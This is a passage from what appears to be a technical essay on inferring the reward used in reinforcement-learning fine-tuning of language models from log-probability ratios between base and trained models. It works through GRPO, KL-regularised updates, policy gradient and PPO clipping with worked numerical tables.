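| A | 1 | 4.48 | 1.50 | 6.45 | 7.95 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.52 | 2.43 | 2.95 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.11 | −2.21 | 0.16 | −2.05 |

The raw log-ratio is 2.73 higher for B than for the wrong answers, and 3.71 higher for A. An observer who treated the update as an exact tilt would conclude that B earned 74% of A's reward, and would underestimate the length penalty by almost half. The sums are 5 apart, which gives the correct figure of 50%.

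The correction also works with other baselines, because changing the baseline only shifts every sum for a prompt by the same amount. For OAPL, the constant multiplying ρ becomes the KL divergence plus 1/τ times the gap between the mean reward and the baseline. The observer would have to know or estimate that gap.

Small changes to the loss also change the formula. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues divide each response's squared error by its length in tokens. By the same derivation, the constant multiplying ρ is then proportional to the response's length. With the example's settings, a correct response twice as long as another correct response has a ρ only a little over half as large, although both earned the same reward. An observer who used the uncorrected log-ratios, or the formula above, would infer a length penalty that the developer never included in the reward.

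### Several updates, and comparisons between prompts

When several updates are added together, the log-ratio between the first and last policies is

Σ_t Δ_t/τ − Σ_t KL( π_t ‖ π_{t+1} ) · ρ_t

To compute each term in the second sum, we need ρ for that update, but we can recover only the product of all the ρ's from the first and last models.

Suppose the developer repeats the update in the table once with the same rewards. The final log-ratios are 1.61 for A, −3.54 for B and −11.26 for C and D. An observer who has only the base and final models can explain these numbers in several ways. If they came from one large update, B's reward was 14% of A's. If they came from two updates, as they did here, it was 50%. If they came from very many tiny updates, the rule is close to an exact tilt and it was 60%. With exact steps, the number of updates would affect only the scale of the recovered reward,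 but here it also affects the proportions within a prompt. The observer can still recover the order of the rewards if the reward stays constant, because every update preserves that order.

The checkpoint from between the two updates would settle the question. Relying on intermediate checkpoints is impractical for a run with hundreds of updates, unless the developer saved and published every policy. It is much more realistic for OAPL's programming run, which had only two rounds, because Ritter and colleagues released checkpoints from both.

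Comparisons between prompts suffer even after a single update. Suppose a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one on every prompt, and τ = 0.1:

| Success rate before | Gap, exact step | Gap, mean baseline | Success rate after, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.99999 |

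Someone who assumed a common scale would think correctness was worth almost three times as much on the easiest problem as on the one with a success rate of 0.05. A second update would add 9.3 to the gap at 0.21 and 10 to the gap at 0.9. Once the model solves both problems reliably, their gaps grow at the same rate, so the lasting difference comes from updates made while a problem was still hard.

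A larger τ makes each update smaller and reduces the distortion. With τ = 1, the gaps for the same five success rates lie between 0.91 and 0.99, compared with an exact gap of 1. Once updates are this small, doubling both τ and the number of updates cuts the total error to about a quarter. The published experiments use much smaller coefficients, from 0.001 for OAPL to 0.1 for the larger model of Xu and colleagues. But the actual updates may be smaller than these values imply, because the optimiser takes a limited number of steps and may stop well before the minimum.

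An observer who knows how much reward correctness adds can still calibrate each prompt separately. This removes the difference in scale between prompts, but not the distortion within each prompt. In the one-update example, calibrating on A and C would lead the observer to estimate the length penalty on B at 0.26 points instead of 0.5. On a different prompt, the estimate for the same penalty would be different.

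## GRPO and DeepSeek-R1: standardised rewards, fixed references and resets

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), DeepSeek's algorithm for R1, differs from Kimi k1.5's loss in two ways that affect inversion. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards on that prompt, and its KL term penalises divergence from a reference policy that may be hundreds of updates old. The division preserves the proportions between rewards within a prompt but changes their scale from one prompt to the next. Whether the tilts add up depends on when, if ever, the developer replaces the reference.

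### Dividing by the standard deviation

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses from the previous policy. Response i gets the advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

or zero if all the rewards are equal. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the group mean saves the developer from training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict rewards. The division makes the units of the reward irrelevant. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and −1.

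With rewards of 1 and 0 and a large group, the mean is the success rate p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct response therefore has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). The difference between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)):

| Success rate | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Difference | Average difference, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 | 3.73 |
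| 0.21 | 1.94 | −0.52 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 | 2.85 |

Mroueh (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO mainly reinforces the rare successes on hard prompts and penalises the rare failures on easy ones. Without the division, the difference would be 1 in every row.

The last column is closer to practice, because *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. At a success rate of 0.01, 85% of such groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing. In a group with one correct response, the difference is 4.13. As the success rate approaches 0 or 1, the average difference approaches √15, or about 3.87, so one update distorts the comparison between prompts by a factor of about two at most.

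Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in groups of two, the better response always gets a standardised reward of 1 and the worse one −1. If the original rewards are 1 and 0, the average difference between correct and wrong responses is exactly 1 at every success rate, so the distortion between prompts disappears. But the standardised rewards depend only on which response was better, not on how much better it was. Suppose A earns one point, B half a point because it is long, and C and D nothing. With the base probabilities from the earlier example, B's average margin over a wrong answer is 79% of A's, instead of the 50% in the original rewards.

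The division also inflates minor rewards on prompts where correctness no longer varies. Suppose a model always solves a problem, and half of its solutions lose 0.1 points for length. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the short and long solutions differ by 2 in advantage, as much as a right and a wrong answer at a success rate of 0.5. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero, an earlier model trained without it, mixed Chinese and English. On problems that R1 always solved in the required format, the entire training signal would have come from small differences in that share. Someone comparing log-ratios across prompts could conclude that DeepSeek cared as much about language as about correctness.

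### Standardised rewards in exact steps

Suppose a developer used these advantages in exact KL steps from the previous policy. Each update would add η times the difference in reward, divided by that update's standard deviation. After T updates, the log-ratio gap between responses y and y′ is

η · ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) · Σ_t 1/σ_t(x)

where σ_t(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards on prompt x at update t. For correct and wrong answers, each term in the sum depends on the success rate at that moment, so the total depends on the prompt's whole history. Five updates with η = 0.1 and large groups give:

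| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gap, standardised rewards | Gap, raw rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.79 | 0.5 |
| 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.45 | 0.5 |

A correct answer earned one point on all four prompts, but the gaps differ by a factor of 2.7.

Within a prompt, the distortion is much smaller than with Kimi's mean baseline. As long as the reward function stays the same, the same factor multiplies every difference in reward between answers. Calibrating each prompt on a right and a wrong answer therefore gives an accurate estimate of the length penalty.

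If the reward changes during training, each version of it has a different weight, even with a constant step size. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, for example, lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. To weight the old and new rewards correctly, an observer would need intermediate checkpoints to work out the standard deviation on each prompt throughout training.

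### A fixed reference keeps only the latest tilt

The published GRPO objective doesn't take exact KL steps from the previous policy. It subtracts β times a KL penalty to a separate reference policy. Mroueh analyses the case where this reference never changes, leaving out the ratio clip and assuming that each round of training finds the exact optimum. The policy after round n is then

π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( A_{n−1}(x, y) / β )

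where A_{n−1} is the reward standardised under the policy from the round before. Each round starts again from the same reference, so the new tilt replaces the old one instead of adding to it. After a thousand rounds, the log-ratio to the reference still contains a single standardised reward. The earlier history matters only because it led to the last success rate.

That success rate follows a recursion, which is simplest in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

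log-odds of p_n = log-odds of p_ref + 1 / ( β √( p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) ) )

Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to keep the last term finite when p is 0 or 1. For the example prompt with β = 1, the success rate rises from 0.21 to 0.76, then falls to 0.73, 0.72 and 0.71, and settles at 0.704. Mroueh proves that any such fixed point is higher than the reference policy's success rate.

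At a fixed point p*, the observer can solve for β:

β = 1 / ( √( p*(1 − p*) ) · ( log-odds of p* − log-odds of p_ref ) )

In the example, the log-odds rise by 2.19 and the standard deviation is 0.457, which gives β = 1. The observer needs to know only which answers are correct.

The same idea works for any reward, even an unknown one. Standardised rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so at the fixed point the log-ratios of the final policy's own responses have a standard deviation of 1/β on every prompt. The observer can therefore find β, which isn't possible with an ordinary exact tilt, but can't find the scale of each prompt's rewards, because standardising removes it. If the standard deviation varied between prompts, that would be a sign that training had not reached the fixed point.

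Small differences in a prompt's reference success rate can have large effects. With β = 1, the success rate settles at 0.81 if the reference rate is 0.25, but eventually climbs to almost 1 if the reference rate is 0.26. At that point only Mroueh's small constant limits the log-ratio gap. On some prompts the success rate never settles. With β = 5 and a reference rate of 0.001, the success rate in Mroueh's recursion jumps to 0.35, falls back to 0.0015 and rises again to 0.14, so the log-ratios depend heavily on when training stops.

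Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on individual problems moved towards their predicted fixed points but on average stopped some way short. Mroueh attributes this gap to computational and statistical errors.

The shortfall is large. With β = 0.1, a single exact round would raise the success rate on any prompt that starts at 1% or more to above 99.999%. If a problem's success rate had gone from 0.21 to 0.375, the formula for β would return about 2.5, 25 times the true value. This experiment supports the general direction of the theory but gives little reason to trust inversion at the fixed point.

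### GRPO's penalty is not the usual KL divergence

Mroueh's result assumes the usual KL penalty. GRPO instead estimates the penalty from each sampled response as

π_ref/π − log( π_ref/π ) − 1

The average of this expression over responses from the current policy equals the KL divergence from the current policy to the reference. But GRPO averages it over responses it has already sampled, and the gradient of that average doesn't account for how a change in the policy would change the sample. Vojnovic and Yun show that, when the policy has stopped changing, this gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). They suspect this may not have been intended.

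A policy that has stopped changing then satisfies, without clipping,

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / ( 1 − A(x, y)/β )

where A is the response's average standardised advantage under that same policy. This is not an exponential tilt. The inverse is also different, because the advantage depends on the reciprocal of the probability ratio and not on its logarithm:

A(x, y) = β · ( 1 − π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) )

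With β = 1, large groups, and the rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 from above, the final policy has these values:

| Response | Reward | π/π_ref | Log-ratio | 1 − π_ref/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.34 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.31 | −0.37 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.41 | −0.89 | −1.44 |

An observer who used log-ratios would conclude that B earned 28% of A's reward, but the correct figure is 50%, as shown in the last column. The order of the rewards is the same in both columns, so an observer can achieve the weakest grade of recovery without knowing which penalty the developer used.

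For small β, the two penalties lead to very different policies. *DeepSeek-R1* uses β = 0.001. With groups of 16 and a reference success rate of 0.21, an exponential tilt would require a log-ratio gap in the thousands. Under the formula from Vojnovic and Yun, the success rate settles at about 0.9998 and the gap is 9.8. A long run could conceivably reach that gap on some prompts, although at that success rate only about one group in 300 contains a wrong answer to learn from.

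### Resetting the reference

DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps while training R1-Zero and during R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance exploration against stability.

Training therefore uses three policies. The policy being trained changes at every step, the policy that generates responses changes every 16 steps, and the reference policy changes every 400. In this recipe, the reference policy is usually neither the base model nor the previous policy.

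*Scaling Up RL* describes eight successive training runs by NVIDIA on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The developers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule, and reinitialised the optimiser at the same time. They report one reset at the start of the second run and two more during the sixth and seventh. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply.

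*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same technique under the name ProRL. Both works justify it by pointing out that, as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term comes to dominate the loss and holds back further updates.

This is surprising with a β of only 0.0001, but the form of the estimator may help to explain it. According to the survey, the penalty adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to the weight on each token's gradient. If the policy samples a token that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, this term is about 1, as large as a typical advantage.

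Resets make the tilts add up again. Suppose training converges to the exact optimum before each reset, with the usual KL penalty. The policy at the end of a period is then the policy from the start of that period, tilted by A/β. Over K periods, the intermediate references cancel, just as the intermediate policies do in mirror descent:

log π_K(y | x) − log π_base(y | x) = (1/β) · Σ_i A_i(x, y) − (a constant for the prompt)

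Here A_i is the reward standardised under the policy at the end of period i. The sum has one term per reset period, however many gradient steps each period contains. With β = 2 and a fixed reference, the prompt that starts at 0.21 settles at 0.42, no matter how long training lasts. If the developer then resets the reference, the prompt settles at 0.68, and the total log-ratio gap rises from 1.01 to 2.09.

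R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400 steps. To separate the periods' contributions, an observer would need the base model, the final model and the 25 reference policies from steps 400, 800 and so on up to 10,000. The observer could also undo the standardisation by measuring each reference's success rate on a prompt.

These references matter even more with GRPO's own penalty, because reciprocals, unlike logarithms, don't add up across periods. The observer has to apply the reciprocal formula to each period separately, and for the NVIDIA model would need the policy saved at each reset. That model's rewards also differed between periods, because its developers added instruction-following data in the third run and a penalty for responses that fail to end properly in the fourth.

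The assumption that each period converges is the weakest part of this argument. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps made 1.6 passes over its training questions, so a 400-step period covered only about 6% of a pass. Most questions did not come up in a given period, and any change in their log-ratios came from training on other questions. With so little training per question and such a small β, the learning rate and the number of steps probably affected the size of the tilt much more than the penalty did.

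Experiments also suggest that resets don't simply add up exact tilts. If they did, i periods with raw rewards and coefficient β would give the same policy as one optimisation with coefficient β/i and the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with gradually weakening the penalty in this way, in training with a learned reward model. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous period, while a weaker penalty to the original reference does not.

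### Dropping the division

DeepSeek later changed both features that complicate inversion. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer no longer depends on the success rate.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also multiplies each token's penalty by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, which makes the gradient match that of the usual KL divergence. DeepSeek made the change because the original estimator put very large weights on tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference, which made updates noisy and training unstable.

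Vojnovic and Yun had already analysed both modifications. With the corrected penalty alone, the final policy is an exponential tilt of the reference by the standardised advantage. If the developer also drops the division, the policy is close to the exact tilt by the reward itself. Subtracting the group mean shrinks all reward differences by the same factor for every prompt (15/16 in groups of 16). Without clipping, one could therefore recover reward differences within and between prompts, up to a single scale, from a run that converged under these rules.

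DeepSeek-V3.2 would be an interesting model to read a reward back from, because its rewards for reasoning tasks include a length penalty and a language-consistency term. But DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for six domains, then trained the final model on their outputs before its last stage of reinforcement learning. The log-ratio to the base model therefore reflects that imitation as well as the reward. DeepSeek also reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Without a penalty, there is no reference policy to compare with, and the log-ratios depend entirely on how the gradient updates move the probabilities.

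## Plain policy gradient: when updates are weighted by probability

Some recipes have no KL penalty and take only one gradient step on each fresh batch of responses. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) describes GRPO this way. At that step, the current policy is still the one that generated the responses, so every probability ratio is 1 and the ratio clip has no effect. The update is therefore plain policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) shows that GRPO's gradient at this point is the plain policy gradient with each response's contribution divided by its length and by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards.

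The plain policy gradient update moves common responses much further than rare ones that earned the same reward, so it is not an exponential tilt, however small the step.

### Why common responses move further

The effect is easiest to see in a tabular softmax policy, which gives each response y its own adjustable score, or logit, θ_y. The response's probability is exp(θ_y) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Raising θ_y slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other response y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). With rewards of 1 and 0, the effect on the average reward J is

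∂J/∂θ_y = π(y) · r(y) − π(y) · Σ_y′ π(y′) · r(y′) = π(y) · ( r(y) − p )

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) derives the same product of probability and advantage for reinforcement learning in general. A step with learning rate α therefore changes the logit of y by απ(y)(r(y) − p).

The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, removes the factor π(y) by multiplying the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a tabular softmax policy, the resulting update is an exponential tilt by the advantage. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that this is also the exact mirror-descent step with a KL penalty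 to the current policy.

In the four-response example, the first step changes the logits as follows:

| Response | Base probability | Advantage | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.158α | 0.79η |
| B, correct | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.0079α | 0.79η |
| C, wrong | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.147α | −0.21η |
| D, wrong | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.0189α | −0.21η |

A and B are equally correct, but the plain gradient raises A's logit twenty times as much as B's. It points in the direction that gains the most reward for a given distance in the logits, and raising B's logit gains little because B is so rare. The natural gradient measures distance by KL divergence instead. Raising B's logit barely changes the policy, so it adds very little divergence, and B's logit can rise as much as A's.

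If every response starts out equally likely, the first steps of the two methods differ only in scale. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) starts from such a uniform policy, as theoretical work often does, but a language model's base policy is very far from uniform.

In practice, the trainer samples responses instead of computing the exact gradient. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the update for one sampled token, and the same formula applies to whole responses. Sampling a response y raises its logit by α(1 − π(y)) times its advantage and lowers the logit of each other response in proportion to that other response's probability. One sample of B raises B's logit by 0.78α, slightly more than the 0.63α by which one sample of A raises A's. The twentyfold difference in the exact gradient arises because the policy generates A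 twenty times as often.

### What accumulates over a run

Adding up the updates gives

log π_T(y) − log π_base(y) = α · Σ_t π_t(y) · ( r(y) − p_t ) − (a constant for the prompt)

The log-ratio therefore reflects a response's advantage multiplied by how often the policy produced it. Differences between responses compound because a response that gains probability also gets more weight in later updates.

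Suppose training takes many very small steps until the success rate reaches 0.975, the level that ten exact KL steps reached earlier:

| Response | Log-ratio, exact KL steps | Log-ratio, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| B, correct | 1.54 | −1.43 |
| C, wrong | −3.46 | −3.80 |
| D, wrong | −3.46 | −2.26 |

B earned full reward every time the policy produced it, but its probability fell from 0.01 to 0.0024. Its logit rose by only 0.05 while A's rose by 3.06, so A ended up with most of the probability. With exact steps, B's probability would have risen to 0.046.

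With rewards of 1 and 0, the order is still correct, because exact gradient steps only raise the logits of correct responses and only lower those of wrong ones. But the proportions are far off: B's margin is 44% of A's when measured from C, and 22% when measured from D. An observer whose results differ this much between two wrong responses should suspect that the update was not a tilt.

There is an exact inverse for this idealised case. If the steps are very small and the reward stays constant, then for every response to the prompt

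1/π_base(y) − 1/( Z · π_T(y) ) = S · r(y) − c

where Z, S and c depend only on the prompt. An observer who knows that two responses earned the same reward can solve for Z, which is 4.38 here. The left-hand side is then 4.8 for both A and B, and −13.2 for both C and D. This recovers the rewards up to an unknown scale and constant for each prompt, using only the first and last policies.

The formula also shows why this won't work for individual chains of reasoning. If a response has probability 10⁻⁴⁶, both reciprocals are so large that the reward term is negligible. In a tabular policy, every response that rare would have a log-ratio of almost exactly −log Z (−1.48 in the example), whether it was right or wrong. The difference between right and wrong responses would be too small to recover from any realistic measurement of the probabilities.

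### How the best response can become rarer

With more than two reward levels, even the order of the inferred rewards can be wrong. Suppose B earns one point, A earns 0.9 because of a small formatting fault, and C and D earn zero. The average reward is 0.19, so the first step raises A's logit by 0.142α and B's by only 0.0081α. An observer would conclude that the developer preferred A to B.

Huang and colleagues prove how serious this can become, using a construction with a single prompt and a small number ε. The best response has reward 1 and base probability 1/6, and the runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and base probability 1/3. About 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability. The base model needs six attempts on average to find the best response, so C_base is 6. The policy is tabular and the gradients are exact, which rules out sampling noise and shared parameters as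 causes.

With ε = 0.001, the runner-up's reward is 0.997. At first, both good responses score about half a point above the average reward, but the runner-up is twice as common, so its logit rises twice as fast. As the runner-up's probability grows, the average reward approaches 0.997 and the best response's advantage shrinks towards 0.003. The update to the best response's logit multiplies this small advantage by the response's probability, which is also falling.

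After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has risen from 0.50 to above 0.996, while the probability of the best response has fallen from one in six to about one in 3,000. Its log-ratio is about −6.2, compared with 1.1 for the runner-up and −6.9 for the worthless responses. Someone who read these log-ratios as an exact tilt would conclude that the developer had punished the best response, and that its reward exceeded a worthless response's by about a tenth as much as the runner-up's did.

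With more training, the order would eventually become correct, but no feasible run is long enough. For ε = 0.001, the proof shows that the best response's probability must fall below about 5 × 10⁻²⁷ before the policy can settle within 0.001 of the maximum reward. At this learning rate, that takes at least 4 × 10²⁵ steps. The average reward rises throughout this decline, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse.

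A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. Its coefficient can be at most about 0.002 if the final policy is to come within 0.001 of the maximum, which is twice the value DeepSeek used for R1. The penalty favours a response that has become rarer than in the base model, but the gradient also multiplies this effect by the response's probability. In the example, the best response's probability still falls below 1 in 387 at some point. For smaller ε, its lowest probability shrinks exponentially in 1/√ε, and the number of steps grows correspondingly.

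Huang and colleagues compared policy gradient with PPO-NoClip, which takes several unclipped gradient steps under a strong KL penalty and then resets the reference to the latest policy. They used an easier version of the problem, in which the second-best response had a reward of 0.8 and the base model gave the best response a probability of 1/16. Policy gradient with a weak penalty to the base model first reached an average reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. PPO-NoClip needed 2,911 steps when it reset the reference every 100 steps, and 520 when it reset every 10.

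Resetting the reference after every step amounts to plain policy gradient, and it was slower than resetting every 10 steps. The speedup therefore comes from taking several steps against each reference, which brings the update closer to an exact tilt.

If rewards are only 1 and 0, the best responses are the correct ones, and with exact gradients and small steps their combined probability keeps rising. But a similar problem can arise between strategies. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) analyzes a model that first picks a reasoning pattern and then answers, with a fixed success rate for each pattern. A pattern that works 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9, even though each answer scores 1 or 0.

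Chen and colleagues prove that training without a KL penalty converges quickly if the base model's overall accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best. If the second-best pattern also beats the overall accuracy, it can delay convergence to the best one. Their bound on the delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer in the base model. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the delay must be long, whereas the theorem of Huang and colleagues does prove this for its construction. In experiments on long arithmetic expressions, some starting models switched quickly to the best pattern, while others made slow progress at first.

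### Shared weights and optimisers

A neural network has no separate logit for each response. To first order, a gradient step changes the log-probability of y by

α · Σ_y′ π(y′) · ( r(y′) − p ) · K(y, y′)

where K(y, y′) is the inner product of the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. It is large when a change in the weights that favours one response also favours the other. A rare correct solution can therefore rise along with common correct solutions that resemble it. The weighting by probability then applies to whole families of similar responses, and an unusual but correct approach is still at a disadvantage.

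Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that the expected change in an individual token's logit is also proportional to the token's probability. The logit of a rare token that would lead to the best outcome hardly changes early in training, and may rise later once the more probable good token has levelled off.

Yao and colleagues suggest learning only from below-average responses, which largely preserved the base model's diversity in their experiments. In a tabular policy, updates would still be weighted by probability. On the first step, A's logit would rise by 0.033α and B's by 0.0017α, a twentyfold difference.

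The optimiser also changes the weighting. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its gradients. If the four logits were the parameters and the gradients were exact, Adam's first step would raise A and B by α each and lower C and D by α each. This would remove the twentyfold difference, but also much of the information about the size of the reward. B would rise by the same α even if it earned only half a point, because its reward would still be above average. In a real network, Adam rescales the updates to millions of shared weights, and the effect on any particular response is hard to predict.

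*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning with plain gradient descent and matched the accuracy of AdamW, a variant of Adam, while using 15.7 GB less memory. Two optimisers that weight gradients differently can therefore reach similar accuracy, so an observer cannot tell from a benchmark score which weighting to undo.

Adam also uses momentum. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) explains that momentum spreads each gradient's contribution over the current and later updates. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, gradients from before a change in the reward still make up about 35% of the weighted sum ten updates later. The difference between two consecutive checkpoints would then reflect both the old reward and the new one.

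Measuring entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly, indirectly tests which rule real updates resemble. A small change in the logits changes the entropy by minus the covariance between the log-probabilities and the logit changes. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), the formula for the logit change multiplies the advantage by the token's probability for GRPO but not for the natural gradient, so the entropy should change differently under the two rules.

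*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared both predictions with the entropy changes in GRPO runs and found only weak correlations. The paper suggests that the optimiser may be the cause, because the predictions assume plain gradient descent. Entropy is an average over many tokens, so the result is weak evidence about any one response's log-ratio, but it gives an observer no good reason to trust either formula on a real model.

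According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), taking more steps on the same batch can change whether common or rare tokens dominate GRPO's gradient.

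## PPO's ratio clip and the divergence limits proposed to replace it

When a developer takes several gradient steps on one batch, the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses. Most recipes limit this movement with PPO's ratio clip. The clip is a poor substitute for a KL penalty when reading a reward back. Many different policies maximise the clipped objective, and which policies do so depends mainly on whether each response scored above or below average, not on the size of the difference. Real runs also stop long before they reach a maximum, so the log-ratios depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

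### From TRPO's constraint to the clip

PPO grew out of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. As before, π_t is the previous policy, and ρ is a response's probability under the new policy π divided by its probability under π_t. The average of ρ times the advantage, over responses from π_t, estimates how much reward the new policy gains. Schulman and colleagues proved that the true gain is at least this estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. TRPO therefore maximises the estimate while keeping the average KL(π_t ‖ π) below a limit.

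The guarantee is weak for long responses. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for language models that uses total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For responses of T tokens and rewards of at most 1, this version subtracts a penalty of 2T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any token. With 1,000 tokens and a largest total variation of only 0.001, the penalty is about 2, more than any possible gain.

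If a whole response counts as one action, TRPO's exact solution has a simple inverse:

π_t(y | x) / π(y | x) = ( c(x) − r(x, y) ) / λ

Here λ is the constraint's multiplier and c(x) is a constant for the prompt. Reward differences are proportional to differences in the reciprocal ratio, and the scale is the same for all prompts. This is the same reciprocal form as with GRPO's penalty, because TRPO's KL divergence also runs from the old policy to the new one. Tomar and colleagues point out that mirror descent uses the opposite direction.

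In practice, TRPO takes a natural-gradient step and shortens it until the constraint holds. For a tabular policy, that step is an exponential tilt, so the updates would add up as in exact mirror descent. But TRPO needs second-order information and is hard to scale to large networks.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from 2017, drops the constraint and maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

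where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the bounds by the nearest bound. Language-model recipes apply it to each token's ratio, often with ε = 0.2. With that value, the minimum works as follows:

| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | below 1.2 | ρ · A | pushes it up |
| Positive | above 1.2 | 1.2 · A | none |
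| Negative | above 0.8 | ρ · A | pushes it down |
| Negative | below 0.8 | 0.8 · A | none |

The minimum matters when a ratio has moved the wrong way. If a good response's ratio has fallen to 0.7, the clipped term alone would be constant and give no gradient to raise it. The minimum selects the unclipped term, which does give that gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

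### Many policies share the maximum

Suppose the clip applies to whole responses and the success rate is 0.21. The objective cannot improve further once every correct response has a ratio of at least 1.2 and every wrong one a ratio of at most 0.8. Multiplying the probability of every wrong response by 0.8 lowers their total from 0.79 to 0.632. The total for correct responses must then rise from 0.21 to 0.368, an average ratio of 1.752, which is well above the clip's upper limit of 1.2.

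The objective does not determine how A and B share that increase, or how far the wrong answers fall. All of these policies reach the same maximum:

| Policy | Ratio, A | Ratio, B | Ratio, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increase | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Most of the increase to A | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Most of the increase to B | 1.20 | 12.8 | 0.80 |
| No wrong answers left | 4.76 | 4.76 | 0 |

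If B earned only half a point, its advantage would still be positive and the set of maximisers would be the same. An observer could tell that A and B scored above average and that C and D scored below. But an observer who saw the third policy would infer that the developer strongly preferred B, although B earned half as much as A. So the observer can't recover even the order of the rewards among above-average responses, which is the weakest grade of recovery.

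At higher success rates, the probability of correct responses can grow by a smaller factor. With p = 0.7, their ratio can reach 1.2 only if the ratio for wrong responses falls to 0.53 or lower. Above p = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, correct responses cannot reach an average ratio of 1.2 even if they take all the probability. Moving more probability to them then always improves the objective, so the exact maximiser removes wrong responses entirely and their log-ratios are minus infinity. At p = 0.9, an exact KL step with η = 0.5 would only multiply the probabilities of wrong responses by 0.63.

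The size of the advantage matters slightly more in this regime, because the responses share a limited amount of probability. Suppose one response has probability 0.6 and reward 1, another has probability 0.3 and reward 0.95, and the rest are wrong. The first rises to its bound of 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for the second, so the second becomes less likely even though its reward was above average.

### What a few gradient steps do

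Which maximiser the policy approaches, and how close it gets, depends on the optimiser. Suppose the policy is tabular and training takes very small steps along the exact gradient of the clipped objective. The ratios for the four responses then develop like this:

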